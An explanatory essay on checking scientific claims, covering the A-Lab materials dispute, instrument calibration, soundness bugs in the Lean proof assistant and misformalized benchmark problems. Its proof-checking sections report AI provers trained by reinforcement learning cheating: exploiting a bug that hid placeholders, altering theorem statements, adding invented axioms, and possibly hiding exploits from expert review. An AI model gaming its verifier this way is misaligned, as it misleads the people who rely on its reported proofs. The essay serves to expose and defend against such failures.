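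Disorder in crystals caused problems for the A-Lab. Two metals in a crystal can occupy separate positions or share the same ones at random, as magnesium and nickel do in well-known mixtures of their oxides. The main database used to choose the A-Lab's targets contains only ordered structures, because the calculations behind it cannot represent a position shared between metals. A known disordered compound can therefore appear in the database as an unknown ordered one.

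Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the A-Lab's results. One of their clearest examples is Mg₃NiO₄, which the A-Lab's team obtained only after regrinding and reheating a sample by hand. In the predicted structure, alternate layers contain different proportions of the two metals, so the arrangement repeats every 4.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For X-rays from a copper source, with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law gives sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 4.2) ≈ 0.183, so the predicted crystal should produce a peak where it deflects the beam by 2θ ≈ 21.1°. The measured pattern had no such peak, as expected for a disordered crystal, in which every layer has the same average composition and reflections from neighbouring layers cancel at that angle.

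The spacing also fitted the known mixture. The repeat distance is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide, and in mixtures it changes roughly in proportion to the composition. The team's own file gave 4.20311, which corresponds to (4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718), or about 26% nickel oxide, close to the 25% in the recipe.

X-ray diffraction cannot always distinguish the ordered form of a compound from the disordered form. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin and antimony atoms differ by only one electron, so the two forms of one lead-tin-antimony oxide give almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's pattern for this oxide as the known disordered form plus some tin oxide.

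The critics examined 36 compounds that the team had classed as full successes, including two that needed manual work, and found at least one problem with 35 of them.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Very poor fit to the measured pattern | 18 |
| Fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
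| Correctly identified, but already known | 3 |

"Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, explained the main error to Chemistry World (2024). Atoms of one element can replace atoms of another without changing a crystal's overall structure, and the A-Lab's software had treated the change in composition as a sign of a new compound.

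Repeated attempts may have added to the errors. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about six per target, and moved on to new ones when the early ones failed. If its software wrongly accepted 5% of failed recipes, a target for which six recipes all failed would still have about a 26% chance of at least one false success.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to early criticism in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he added evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. He accepted that a human could interpret the diffraction patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Evidence about ingredients doesn't settle the dispute, because a mixture of known compounds can have the same average composition as the target.

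*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026, according to *jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese book on automated science. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues say they had meant that the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound mistakenly included in the training data and re-analysed the other 40 successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found that diffraction alone was inconclusive for the other four. The paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partially disordered version of a target as a success. A one-sentence summary in the PubMed Central copy still refers to 41 novel compounds.

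The two analyses conflict less than their totals suggest, because a known disordered compound can count as a success under the corrected paper's definition, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a rediscovery. The critics were right about novelty, the claim that had attracted attention. It is harder to judge whether the robots made the intended compounds. The authors were checking their own work, but they had the original data, and reviewers examined their new analysis. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the patterns from published graphs and do not claim that their fits are definitive.

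This error has since recurred. Microsoft's MatterGen, an AI model that proposes materials, predicted an apparently new compound, TaCr₂O₆, and researchers then made a disordered form of it. Juelsholt, in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, showed that the disordered form was a known compound from the model's own training data.

### How to know that an instrument works

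One way to test an instrument is to check its results against a known answer, but in new research nobody knows the answer yet. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, called this problem the experimenter's regress in his book *Changing Order* (1985). His main example was the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, which should vibrate very slightly as a wave passes. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To decide whose detector worked, physicists had to know whether there were waves to detect, but to know that they needed a working detector. Collins argued that experiment alone could not resolve this, and that the physicists had settled the matter partly by social means, such as judging whom to believe.

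Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, disagreed in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). He argued that researchers can validate an instrument without knowing the answer to the disputed question, for example by calibrating it with a known signal. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber's own method of analysis was worse at finding these pulses, but he replied that real waves might have a different shape. The critics then applied his method to their own data and still found no waves.

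Researchers can also change the object and check that the reading changes as it should. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whose work Franklin built on, gave the example of injecting fluid into a cell and watching the cell swell under the microscope. Agreement between independent methods provides further support. If an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope show the same dots in the same places in a blood cell, both instruments are unlikely to have created them.

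Collins objected that calibration assumes the known signal behaves like the unknown one. The A-Lab shows why this matters, because a program could identify a thousand ordered crystals correctly and still misidentify a disordered one. But researchers can test that assumption, in this case by giving the program known disordered compounds. Franklin's argument is stronger for practical purposes, provided that the calibration includes the kinds of sample the instrument is most likely to get wrong.

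### Running the test

Before measuring, the experimenter should write down the predicted value, how far the measurement may differ from it and what would count as failure. For Mg₃NiO₄, the prediction would have included a peak at 21.1°. When an ordered structure fitted badly and the A-Lab team suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version instead, and their paper said so. This is a reasonable way to find out what was made, but it does not test the original prediction.

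The experiment also needs controls that should fail. Thompson found that circuits that only connected the input to the output could earn a misleading score because of small effects in his measuring equipment. He adjusted the formula until such a circuit scored zero. Weber accidentally ran a control of this kind, and his analysis failed it. He reported that his detector and another laboratory's had responded at the same moments, but the two laboratories had used different time standards, and the matching signals were more than four hours apart. Recordings from deliberately mismatched times should agree only by chance, so excess agreement means that the analysis is at fault.

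A second measurement should rely on a different physical principle. Another X-ray machine would be no better than the first at telling tin from antimony. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei instead of electrons, so they can separate some elements that look alike in X-ray measurements. Chemists can also measure composition, but Leeman and colleagues warn that the usual techniques average over a large part of the sample, so they work best when the sample is pure. After measuring a circuit, the tester should disconnect the extra instrument and check that the circuit still works, given what Layzell found with his oscilloscope.

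Finally, somebody else should run the test somewhere else, with different parts. When Layzell replaced the transistors in his working oscillators with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30%. The circuit that had depended on the soldering iron restarted when he reloaded it, but only if he set the switches in the original order. A new operator could easily have used another order and discovered the problem. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. If the search uses all ten chips, the final test should use another one. Laboratories that repeat a test must also decide what counts as the same experiment.

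### Where experiment is impractical

Physical tests are slow. Thompson's search made about 250,000 evaluations of five seconds each, which took two to three weeks. At that rate, Feldt's 16 million simulated evaluations would take about two and a half years. At its rate of about 21 experiments a day, the A-Lab would need almost 290 years to try one recipe for each of the 2.2 million crystals Google DeepMind has predicted.

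A cheaper approach is to search in simulation and build only a few candidates, ideally including some with middling scores as well as the top scorers. If the middling ones perform as predicted and the top scorers don't, the search has probably exploited the simulator.

Other tests are too dangerous to begin at full scale. Nobody should try an evolved braking controller for the first time with a pilot on board. Engineers can first pull the cable with a motor and then use an unmanned load, but each stage tests only the forces it reproduces.

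Some failures take years to appear, and a search that makes thousands of evaluations has to keep each one too short to reveal them. A circuit that works for five seconds, for example, may drift as its components age. Heat or overload can speed up ageing, but the results are useful only if the device fails in the same way it would in normal use.

Experiment also cannot prove a claim about infinitely many cases. A computer can check a statement about whole numbers for the first billion, but the statement may still be false for a larger number. Mathematicians need a proof to rule that out.

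## Checking that an accepted proof is a real proof

When a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a theorem, the formal statement should follow from its axioms, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read carefully. Usually it does, but in 2025 and 2026 people and AI systems found flaws that made Lean report success for invalid proofs. This section covers those flaws and how to rule them out. Misformalization, in which a valid proof establishes the wrong statement, is a separate problem.

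### From source text to kernel

A Lean user writes definitions, statements and proofs in a text file. Most proofs are lists of tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction". Lean's elaborator reads the file, runs the tactics and builds a proof term, a single expression that contains every step of the argument.

In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair made of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A function that takes such a pair and swaps the two proofs is therefore a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The kernel checks this function by working out the type of each part of it. The new pair must start with a proof of Q, and it does, because the old pair ended with one. If all the types fit, the kernel adds the theorem to the environment, Lean's record of what it has accepted.

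Nobody needs to trust the tactics, because a faulty tactic normally produces a term whose types don't fit. This idea comes from LCF, a system Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. LCF treated theorems as a protected kind of data that only a few functions could create, each of which applied one rule of logic. Users could write any program to search for a proof, but the program had to use those functions to create a theorem. Paulson (2017) writes in *Computational Logic* that users' code can help construct proofs without compromising correctness.

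The LCF design makes proofs easy to trust as long as the kernel is small enough to examine. The proof assistant HOL Light, which follows this design, has a kernel of about 500 lines. Lean's is much larger because it evaluates recursive functions and handles complicated type definitions itself, while HOL Light builds such things from simpler parts outside its kernel. But Lean keeps the whole proof term, so a separately written program can check it again.

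### What a Lean proof relies on

| Layer | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Placeholders and axioms | The proof has no gaps and assumes nothing beyond the standard axioms |
| Compiled code | Any program whose output the proof uses gives the answer its definition implies |
| Programs that run during the build | None of them has changed the statement, the files or the data the kernel receives |
| Kernel | It rejects every invalid term |
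| Machine | The operating system, compiler and hardware run the kernel as its authors wrote it |

Most of the known failures happened above the kernel, where the kernel either never saw the proof or correctly checked something else.

### Placeholders and added axioms

An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", and Lean will treat the missing part as proved but give a warning. An author can also declare any statement to be an axiom, including the theorem itself. Both features are useful for unfinished work. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of "sorry". Ordinary mathematics rarely needs more than three axioms: one makes statements that imply each other equal, one lets equivalent objects count as equal, and the third is the axiom of choice.

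*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug that hid a missing proof. The Lean tactic "apply?" searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, it could insert a "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, and a second error, in the levels Lean uses to rank types, could then suppress the warning. Lean reported success even though no theorem had passed the kernel's normal checks.

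At least three claimed proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a collection of mostly competition problems. The other two, from the model's 7-billion-parameter version, were for PutnamBench, which uses problems from an American university competition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are too few to establish that, but they show that a trained prover can produce false successes through a bug its developers had not noticed.

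The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, found a wider range of cheating when they trained a 560-billion-parameter prover by reinforcement learning, and sorted it into nine patterns. The cheating included changing the theorem's definition or conditions, adding axioms the model had invented, and altering the context in which Lean compiled the file. A kernel that works perfectly can still accept such a file, because it is no longer checking the original problem.

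To stop this, the team wrote a program that converts the original statement and the submitted proof into syntax trees and rejects the proof if the statement has changed. Their Lean server ran version 4.15, which predates the fix to "apply?", so a proof that left the statement unchanged could still be falsely accepted because of that bug.

### Compiled code

Some proofs depend on a long calculation, such as a check that a large number is prime. The kernel can do the calculation from the definitions, but slowly. Lean also has a tactic that compiles the calculation, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. The proof then relies on the correctness of the compiler and of every fast routine that replaces a slower definition.

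In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used a contradiction in Lean to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a file short enough for a screenshot, whereas Anthropic's full formal proof runs to 13 million lines. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that one of Lean's string functions had a logical definition and a separate compiled version. For one extreme input, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled version gave the whole original text. By evaluating the function both ways, the company proved that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

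Lean's editor marked the short proof as correct, but the list of axioms included an extra one for the compiled calculation, so anyone who looked at the list would have known not to rely on the kernel alone. The company found the bug while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and fixed the rest five days later.

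### Programs that run during the build

A Lean file can contain programs, which Lean runs as it reads the file. Mathematicians use them to create new tactics and notation. These programs can also read and write other files, change what the word "theorem" does in the rest of the file, or pass data to the kernel without going through the elaborator. Opening an untrusted file in an editor to inspect it may be enough to run them.

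Milner's design works only if users' code cannot tamper with the protected data. Lean does not ordinarily enforce this, because the user's programs and the kernel share the same memory. Hanson exploited this in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (January 2026) by creating a malformed number that Lean's normal operations could never produce. The kernel's fast arithmetic routines gave contradictory answers when they compared it with an ordinary number, which was enough for another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof's list of axioms contained only one axiom, which was standard.

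Two programs for rechecking finished proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, also accepted Hanson's proof. They load the binary files that Lean produces, which preserved the malformed number. A third program, Comparator, writes the proof out as text and reads it back in. In the text, the malformed number became an ordinary one, and the proof failed.

SafeVerify's developer published a repair less than six hours after Hanson's first message. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, thought the problem extended far beyond numbers. He argued that a kernel cannot guard against every kind of malformed data that someone might place in its memory, so a checker should never load binary files from an untrusted source. Another participant asked why anyone except AI companies should care. The problem is more worrying when a training process rewards a model for every accepted proof and makes millions of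 attempts. A mathematician checking a colleague's work has less reason to worry, since hardly anyone would create such malformed data by accident.

Six months later, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another way for a program inside a Lean file to make the kernel accept a false proof. Lean's developers (2026) fixed the bug on 22 July and pointed out that a program running alongside the kernel could already do the same thing in cruder ways. The bug did not affect Comparator.

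### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug, reported six days later, did affect Comparator. It was found through a claim about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample.

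On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with help from AI. It contained no "sorry" and no extra axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a recent version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Kumar knew he had exploited a bug, and used the disproof to publicise his company, which works with a formally verified proof checker. Lean's developers later explained the failure in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

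The bug was in how the kernel handled nested types. In Lean, a user defines a type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because trees appear inside another type, the list. The kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type to stand in for the list of trees, and checks that type instead.

Some container types, unlike lists, take an extra parameter unrelated to their contents. The auxiliary type omitted this parameter, so the kernel never checked it. Kumar's file used an expression that broke the typing rules as the parameter and derived a contradiction from it.

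Lean's elaborator checks these parameters and would have rejected the definition if it had been written as ordinary source text, but Kumar's file contained a program that passed it straight to the kernel. Exporting the proof as text had exposed Hanson's malformed number, but it did not expose Kumar's invalid expression, which could be written down and read back unchanged. The bug therefore worked against Comparator as well, as Lean's developers (2026) confirmed.

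Nanoda did check the parameter that Lean's kernel ignored, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. It did not check that a projection, an expression that extracts one field from a structure, named the right kind of structure. The invalid expression in Kumar's file was a projection that named the wrong kind. Lean's kernel never examined this expression, and nanoda examined it but wrongly accepted it.

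Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug separately, and a repaired version was available a week before the Lean bug became public. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that his AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had recently become good enough to find them. The current version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

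On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False, which no sound system can prove, and reported it. Lean's developers published a fix an hour later. Breitner reviewed the fix, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

The published explanations differ on what was wrong with Lean's own kernel. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists two missing checks, the one for nested types and a check on structure names like the one missing from nanoda. The postmortem treats only the missing check for nested types as Lean's bug. VulnCheck rates the flaw as medium, at 6.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker must persuade somebody to run an untrusted program. That rating describes the danger to a computer, but for someone relying on a theorem the flaw was as serious as possible, because it could have allowed a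 proof of any statement.

### Why kernels have bugs

The Collatz bug led Lean's developers to examine the rest of the kernel. Lean's developers (2026) list twelve kernel changes in the version released on 10 August. They say five fix soundness bugs, including those Hulin and Kumar found, and that two of the five bugs affected users of Comparator. Most of the other changes add checks in case there are bugs that nobody has found yet.

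Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found seven in Rocq with guidance from experts. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discussed the Collatz case on his blog, Machine Logic, in a post titled *Why is it all in the kernel?*, where he questions how much a kernel should contain. He declined to gloat, since Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, and added that "for all I know, a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow".

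Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel in any of its releases. The developers added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested types and built-in projections to Lean 4's kernel, and these additions introduced bugs. Two years after Carneiro's paper, Hanson exploited a bug in the arithmetic, and Kumar exploited bugs in Lean's nested types and in the projections of nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs.

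However, more people were looking for bugs by then, with better tools, so the comparison with Lean 3 probably overstates how much safer a small kernel is. The sudden rise in 2026 also does not mean that Lean became less reliable that year. VulnCheck lists every version before the July repair as affected by the Collatz bug, so the bug was there long before anyone reported it.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

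Lean's developers recommend Comparator for checking proofs whose authors might be dishonest. It also suits proofs produced by a search, which can't be taken on trust either. The procedure below follows the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*. Each step addresses a different way a false proof could be accepted.

1. **Write the statement in a separate file.** The person checking the proof writes the theorem with its proof left blank, using only libraries they trust. Comparator then confirms that the submitted theorem, and every definition its statement uses, is identical. This catches the altered theorems that the LongCat team found.

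2. **List the permitted axioms.** The usual list contains the three standard ones. Comparator rejects a proof that depends on anything else, which removes open uses of "sorry", invented axioms and compiled calculations such as the one behind the short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

3. **Build the submission in isolation.** Comparator compiles the submitted file in a sandbox, which restricts what its programs can change and, according to Böving, blocks access to the network. Nobody should compile or open the file on the same computer beforehand, because a program inside it could alter the trusted statement. The check would then succeed for the wrong theorem.

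4. **Export the proof as text.** The export contains only definitions, statements and proof terms, with no programs to run. Malformed objects in memory, such as Hanson's number, do not survive the conversion.

5. **Check the exported proof with Lean's kernel.** Comparator passes the exported terms through the kernel again. Anything that a program added to the environment without a check now has to pass one.

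6. **Check it with other kernels, all of them up to date.** Comparator can also run nanoda. A false proof must then get past two separately written programs. An old version weakens this protection, as the Collatz case showed.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend Comparator, but say it does not address the "apply?" bug. Comparator's documentation suggests that it would. The tool looks for each named theorem in the exported file and sends it to the kernel, so a theorem that never passed the kernel should be missing or rejected.

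Comparator needs extra care when a problem asks the solver to supply a definition as well as a proof. For example, a problem might ask whether a conjecture is true or false and require a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to the solver's answer. The solver can define the answer as the conjecture itself, then prove only that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. This passes every formal check but leaves the question open. According to Lean's documentation, a person or another program must always inspect definitions supplied by the solver.

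The procedure still depends on the machine that runs it. A program that escaped from the sandbox could interfere with the check. According to the documentation, the current sandbox has a weakness that Linux 7.1 will fix, and the recommended command includes a separate safeguard until then. A memory fault could also make a proof-checking kernel accept a bad proof, but this is very unlikely, and a second run on another computer would almost certainly expose the error.

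### Comparing independent kernels

Lean users now have dozens of kernels to choose from. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, tests them on proofs that a correct kernel should accept and proofs it should reject. It ranks kernels by how many invalid proofs they accept, because that is the most dangerous mistake, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by speed.

One recent round tested 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Twenty-seven accepted none of the invalid proofs, though some of these gave no verdict on a few. The other nine accepted between one and six. Nanoda and the official kernel rejected all 97. A second check also takes little computing time. The official kernel took about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, while nanoda took 16 minutes and the fastest checker took just over one.

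Lean Kernel Arena keeps known bugs as permanent tests. *Test "nested-unused-param"* contains the flaw from the Collatz disproof. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel still accepts it, but current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean all reject it. *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* records another flaw in the official kernel, which its developers have since fixed. Other kernels rejected the proof in that test, so anyone who also ran one of them would have seen the disagreement.

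A perfect score shows only that a kernel handles the tests correctly. Developers can download most of the suite and adjust their programs until they pass, so passing is weak evidence that a kernel has no undiscovered bugs. The checkers are also less varied than their number suggests, because several are versions of the same program. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug too, because Carneiro had based its treatment of type definitions on the official kernel.

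The round included 30 further tests with no required answer. Lean has no complete written specification, so in unusual cases the official kernel's behavior may be the only standard. When two kernels disagree on one of these cases, it isn't always clear that either has a bug.

### Proving that a kernel is correct

Tests can find bugs in a kernel but cannot show that none are left. A proof about the kernel could show this, and Carneiro began Lean4Lean partly to produce one. Lean4Lean is a complete kernel for Lean 4, written in Lean itself, which makes it possible to prove things about the program in Lean. In 2024 it could check all of Mathlib and was 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

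The verification involves defining Lean's logic precisely, showing that it is consistent, and proving that the program accepts a term only if the logic allows it. Carneiro had already shown on paper that the logic of Lean 3 is consistent if a somewhat strengthened version of standard set theory is. That proof did not apply directly to Lean 4 because of its nested types and some other additions.

Carneiro also found a mistake in his earlier published proof that an expression in Lean cannot have two genuinely different types. One of its technical lemmas is false. The consistency result does not depend on that proof, because other arguments also establish it. But the proof that the kernel works correctly relies on some form of the unique-type property, so Carneiro now lists the property as a conjecture, which he still expects to be true.

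In September 2026, Lean4Lean's treatment of nested types, which contained the Collatz bug, was among its last major parts without a formal account. A finished proof would have exposed the bug, because it would have had to show that the code checked every parameter, and the code skipped one.

Even then, Lean would be checking the proof about Lean4Lean, so a bug in Lean's kernel could in principle let a false proof through. The compiler that turns Lean4Lean into a working program could also introduce an error. A different approach is to translate Lean's complicated type definitions into simpler ones and check those with a verified kernel for a simpler logic. Breitner has started work on the translation.

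### A bet on expert attention

In September 2026 two specialists in formal verification bet $256 on whether a false proof could get past both Comparator and human experts. The bet covers AI-generated Lean proofs that claim a significant result and appear within a year. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine the proof and discuss it in public. The specialist with a background in computer security wins if such a proof passes Comparator and the experts need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, whether because of a software bug or a subtle mistake in the formal statement. Otherwise his opponent, who writes and reviews Lean programs for the Mathlib Initiative, wins.

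The security specialist expects AI companies to train models heavily on Lean, because it gives a clear reward for each correct proof. Reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason for proofs to be an exception. He notes that OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and that outsiders do not know whether its researchers were looking for the bugs or found them when a model cheated in training. He thinks that as models improve, their exploits will become too subtle for a quick expert review.

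The Lean programmer agrees with nearly all of this. He expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will notice in time. Lean lets them examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit that fools the kernel is unlikely to look normal in all of them. For instance, if someone writes the faulty Collatz definition back out as ordinary source text, the elaborator rejects it. Programs that bypass the elaborator also have to call a small set of distinctive functions, which a text search can find. He worries most that a model could hide a small exploit in a hundred million lines of otherwise sound proof.

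Past cases give him some support. *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof* (Sweeney, 2025) records that somebody posted a link to a supposed Lean proof of the conjecture in July 2025. Within five minutes, Michael Rothgang replied that 140 lines was far too short to be believable. Kumar's disproof was much more sophisticated, and Gopinathan reported the underlying bug three days later. But the security specialist accepts that Claude and the people who reviewed the file could tell it was a cheat, though finding the exact bug took longer.

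In both cases, though, the experts had good reason to be suspicious before they started reading. People notice a solution to a famous problem, and they doubt it if it is short. An unremarkable lemma deep inside a large project might never get two expert readers, so even if the Lean programmer wins, we will learn little about results of that kind.

The bet runs until September 2027. The Lean programmer seems more likely to be right about kernel bugs, since experts can run a disputed proof through a dozen other kernels in an afternoon. The security specialist has a better chance if the statement being proved is flawed, because every kernel would accept a valid proof of it and the experts would have to find the mistake by reading the definitions.

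## Checking that a formal statement says what is claimed

Even a perfect proof checker cannot detect misformalization, a mismatch between the formal statement and the claim in prose, because it processes only the formal statement.

Take the claim "some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n". In ordinary arithmetic it is false, since subtracting n from both sides gives −1 = 0. But Lean accepts this proof of it:

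theorem tiny : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩

The proof uses 0 as the number, and "rfl" makes Lean calculate both sides and confirm that they match, which they do because 0 − 1 is 0 in Lean. Lean's natural numbers include zero but no negative numbers, and subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so Lean's designers chose zero for every result that would otherwise be negative. Lean's logic is sound here, but the minus sign stands for a function that differs from ordinary subtraction when the second number is larger than the first. By similar conventions, 2/0 and the real square root of −1 are also 0 in Lean.

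### How statements go wrong

Leaving out a condition makes a theorem broader, and the broader theorem may be false. An exercise in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems, concerns a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space. It asks for a subspace that T maps onto its whole range and that shares only the zero vector with T's null space (the vectors that T sends to zero). The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which makes it slightly more general, but it is still true. Lean's standard axioms include the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space satisfies the exercise. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who audited five collections of Lean problems in 2026, mistakenly call the omitted condition essential. A reviewer needs some knowledge of the mathematics to tell whether a missing condition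 matters.

A theorem's conditions can also contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such a theorem has a trivial proof. In one problem from CombiBench, a combinatorics collection, N was meant to be the smallest period of a sequence, and an early Lean version required that no natural number below N be a period. But shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero is always a period and no positive N could meet the condition. A prover could therefore solve the problem without doing any combinatorics.

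The wrong number type may change a claim at a single value. "For every positive integer n, n − 1 is less than n" is true. If the author declares n as a natural number and does not exclude zero, the statement becomes false, because 0 − 1 is 0 in that type and 0 is not less than itself.

The formal version of a problem with several parts can omit one of them. The auditors found a problem that required proving an inequality and finding the cases in which the two sides are equal. Its Lean version contained only the inequality.

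Errors in definitions are the hardest to see, because the theorem itself may look right. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a Lean formalisation of a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function, and said that it contained no "sorry". Five minutes later, Michael Rothgang quoted a line of the code whose comment described it as a stub, or temporary placeholder, of the zeta function. A theorem about a placeholder is not evidence for a conjecture about the real function.

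For someone judging a claimed proof, a formal statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous than a false one. A sound checker will reject every attempt to prove a false statement, so the error wastes effort but produces no false success. The danger from weak statements is greater when a prover works through hundreds of open problems, because it will tend to solve first the ones that somebody has accidentally made easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, an AI prover, solved Problem 124 without human help, but the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

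### An audit of five collections of problems

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five benchmarks that developers use to measure AI provers. Other groups have copied and modified these benchmarks, so the audit covered 13 variants containing about 10,000 problems. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate that the problem was defective. (One sentence in the paper gives 399, but the figures for the separate variants add up to 398.)

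| Benchmark | Variants | Problems, counting copies | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Most of the checkers look for a risky pattern and then try to show that it is harmless. For example, when a checker finds a − b with natural numbers, it uses Lean's automatic tactics to try to prove from the theorem's conditions that b is no larger than a, which would mean the subtraction behaves normally. If the proof attempt fails, the checker reports a finding, although b may still be no larger than a for a reason the tactics missed. Other checkers look for division by a number that might be zero, or for a logarithm or square root of a number that might be outside the function's usual domain.

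The certified findings are more reliable. One checker searches for specific values that make the theorem false, and another tries to prove that the theorem's conditions contradict one another. A third looks for added axioms and gaps. These account for 199 of the 398 certified findings, and all 199 are in ProverBench.

Dividing 4,833 by the number of problems would not give an error rate, because one statement can trigger several warnings, many warnings are false alarms, and a mistake in the original miniF2F can also appear in up to seven variants. The automatic checkers cannot detect when a formal statement is about the wrong thing, so a problem with no findings may still be badly wrong. Even the 398 certified findings include copies, and they show only that such defects are common enough to matter.

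To see how defects affect scores, the auditors corrected 20 problems whose original versions were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. False statements had therefore made the provers look worse than they were. Pass rates fell when the auditors used a corrected version of ProofNet, in which other researchers had repaired statements that were too weak. Defects that lower scores and defects that raise them can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score does not show that the individual problems are sound.

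### The Navier–Stokes claim

The difference between a formal statement and the intended question drew wide attention in September 2026, when OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity u and pressure p change:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here ν is the fluid's viscosity and f is an external force, such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid doesn't compress. A solution "blows up" if the velocity becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who settled whether this can happen, and Charles Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton, wrote the official problem. It gives four statements, and proving any one of them is enough:

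| Statement | Setting | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite space, no external force | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in space, no external force | The same |
| C | Infinite space, smooth external force allowed | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth solution lasts for ever |
| D | A pattern that repeats in space, smooth external force allowed | The same as C |

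A and C could both be true, even though they sound like opposites. Fluids might always flow smoothly when no external force acts on them and still blow up under a carefully designed force.

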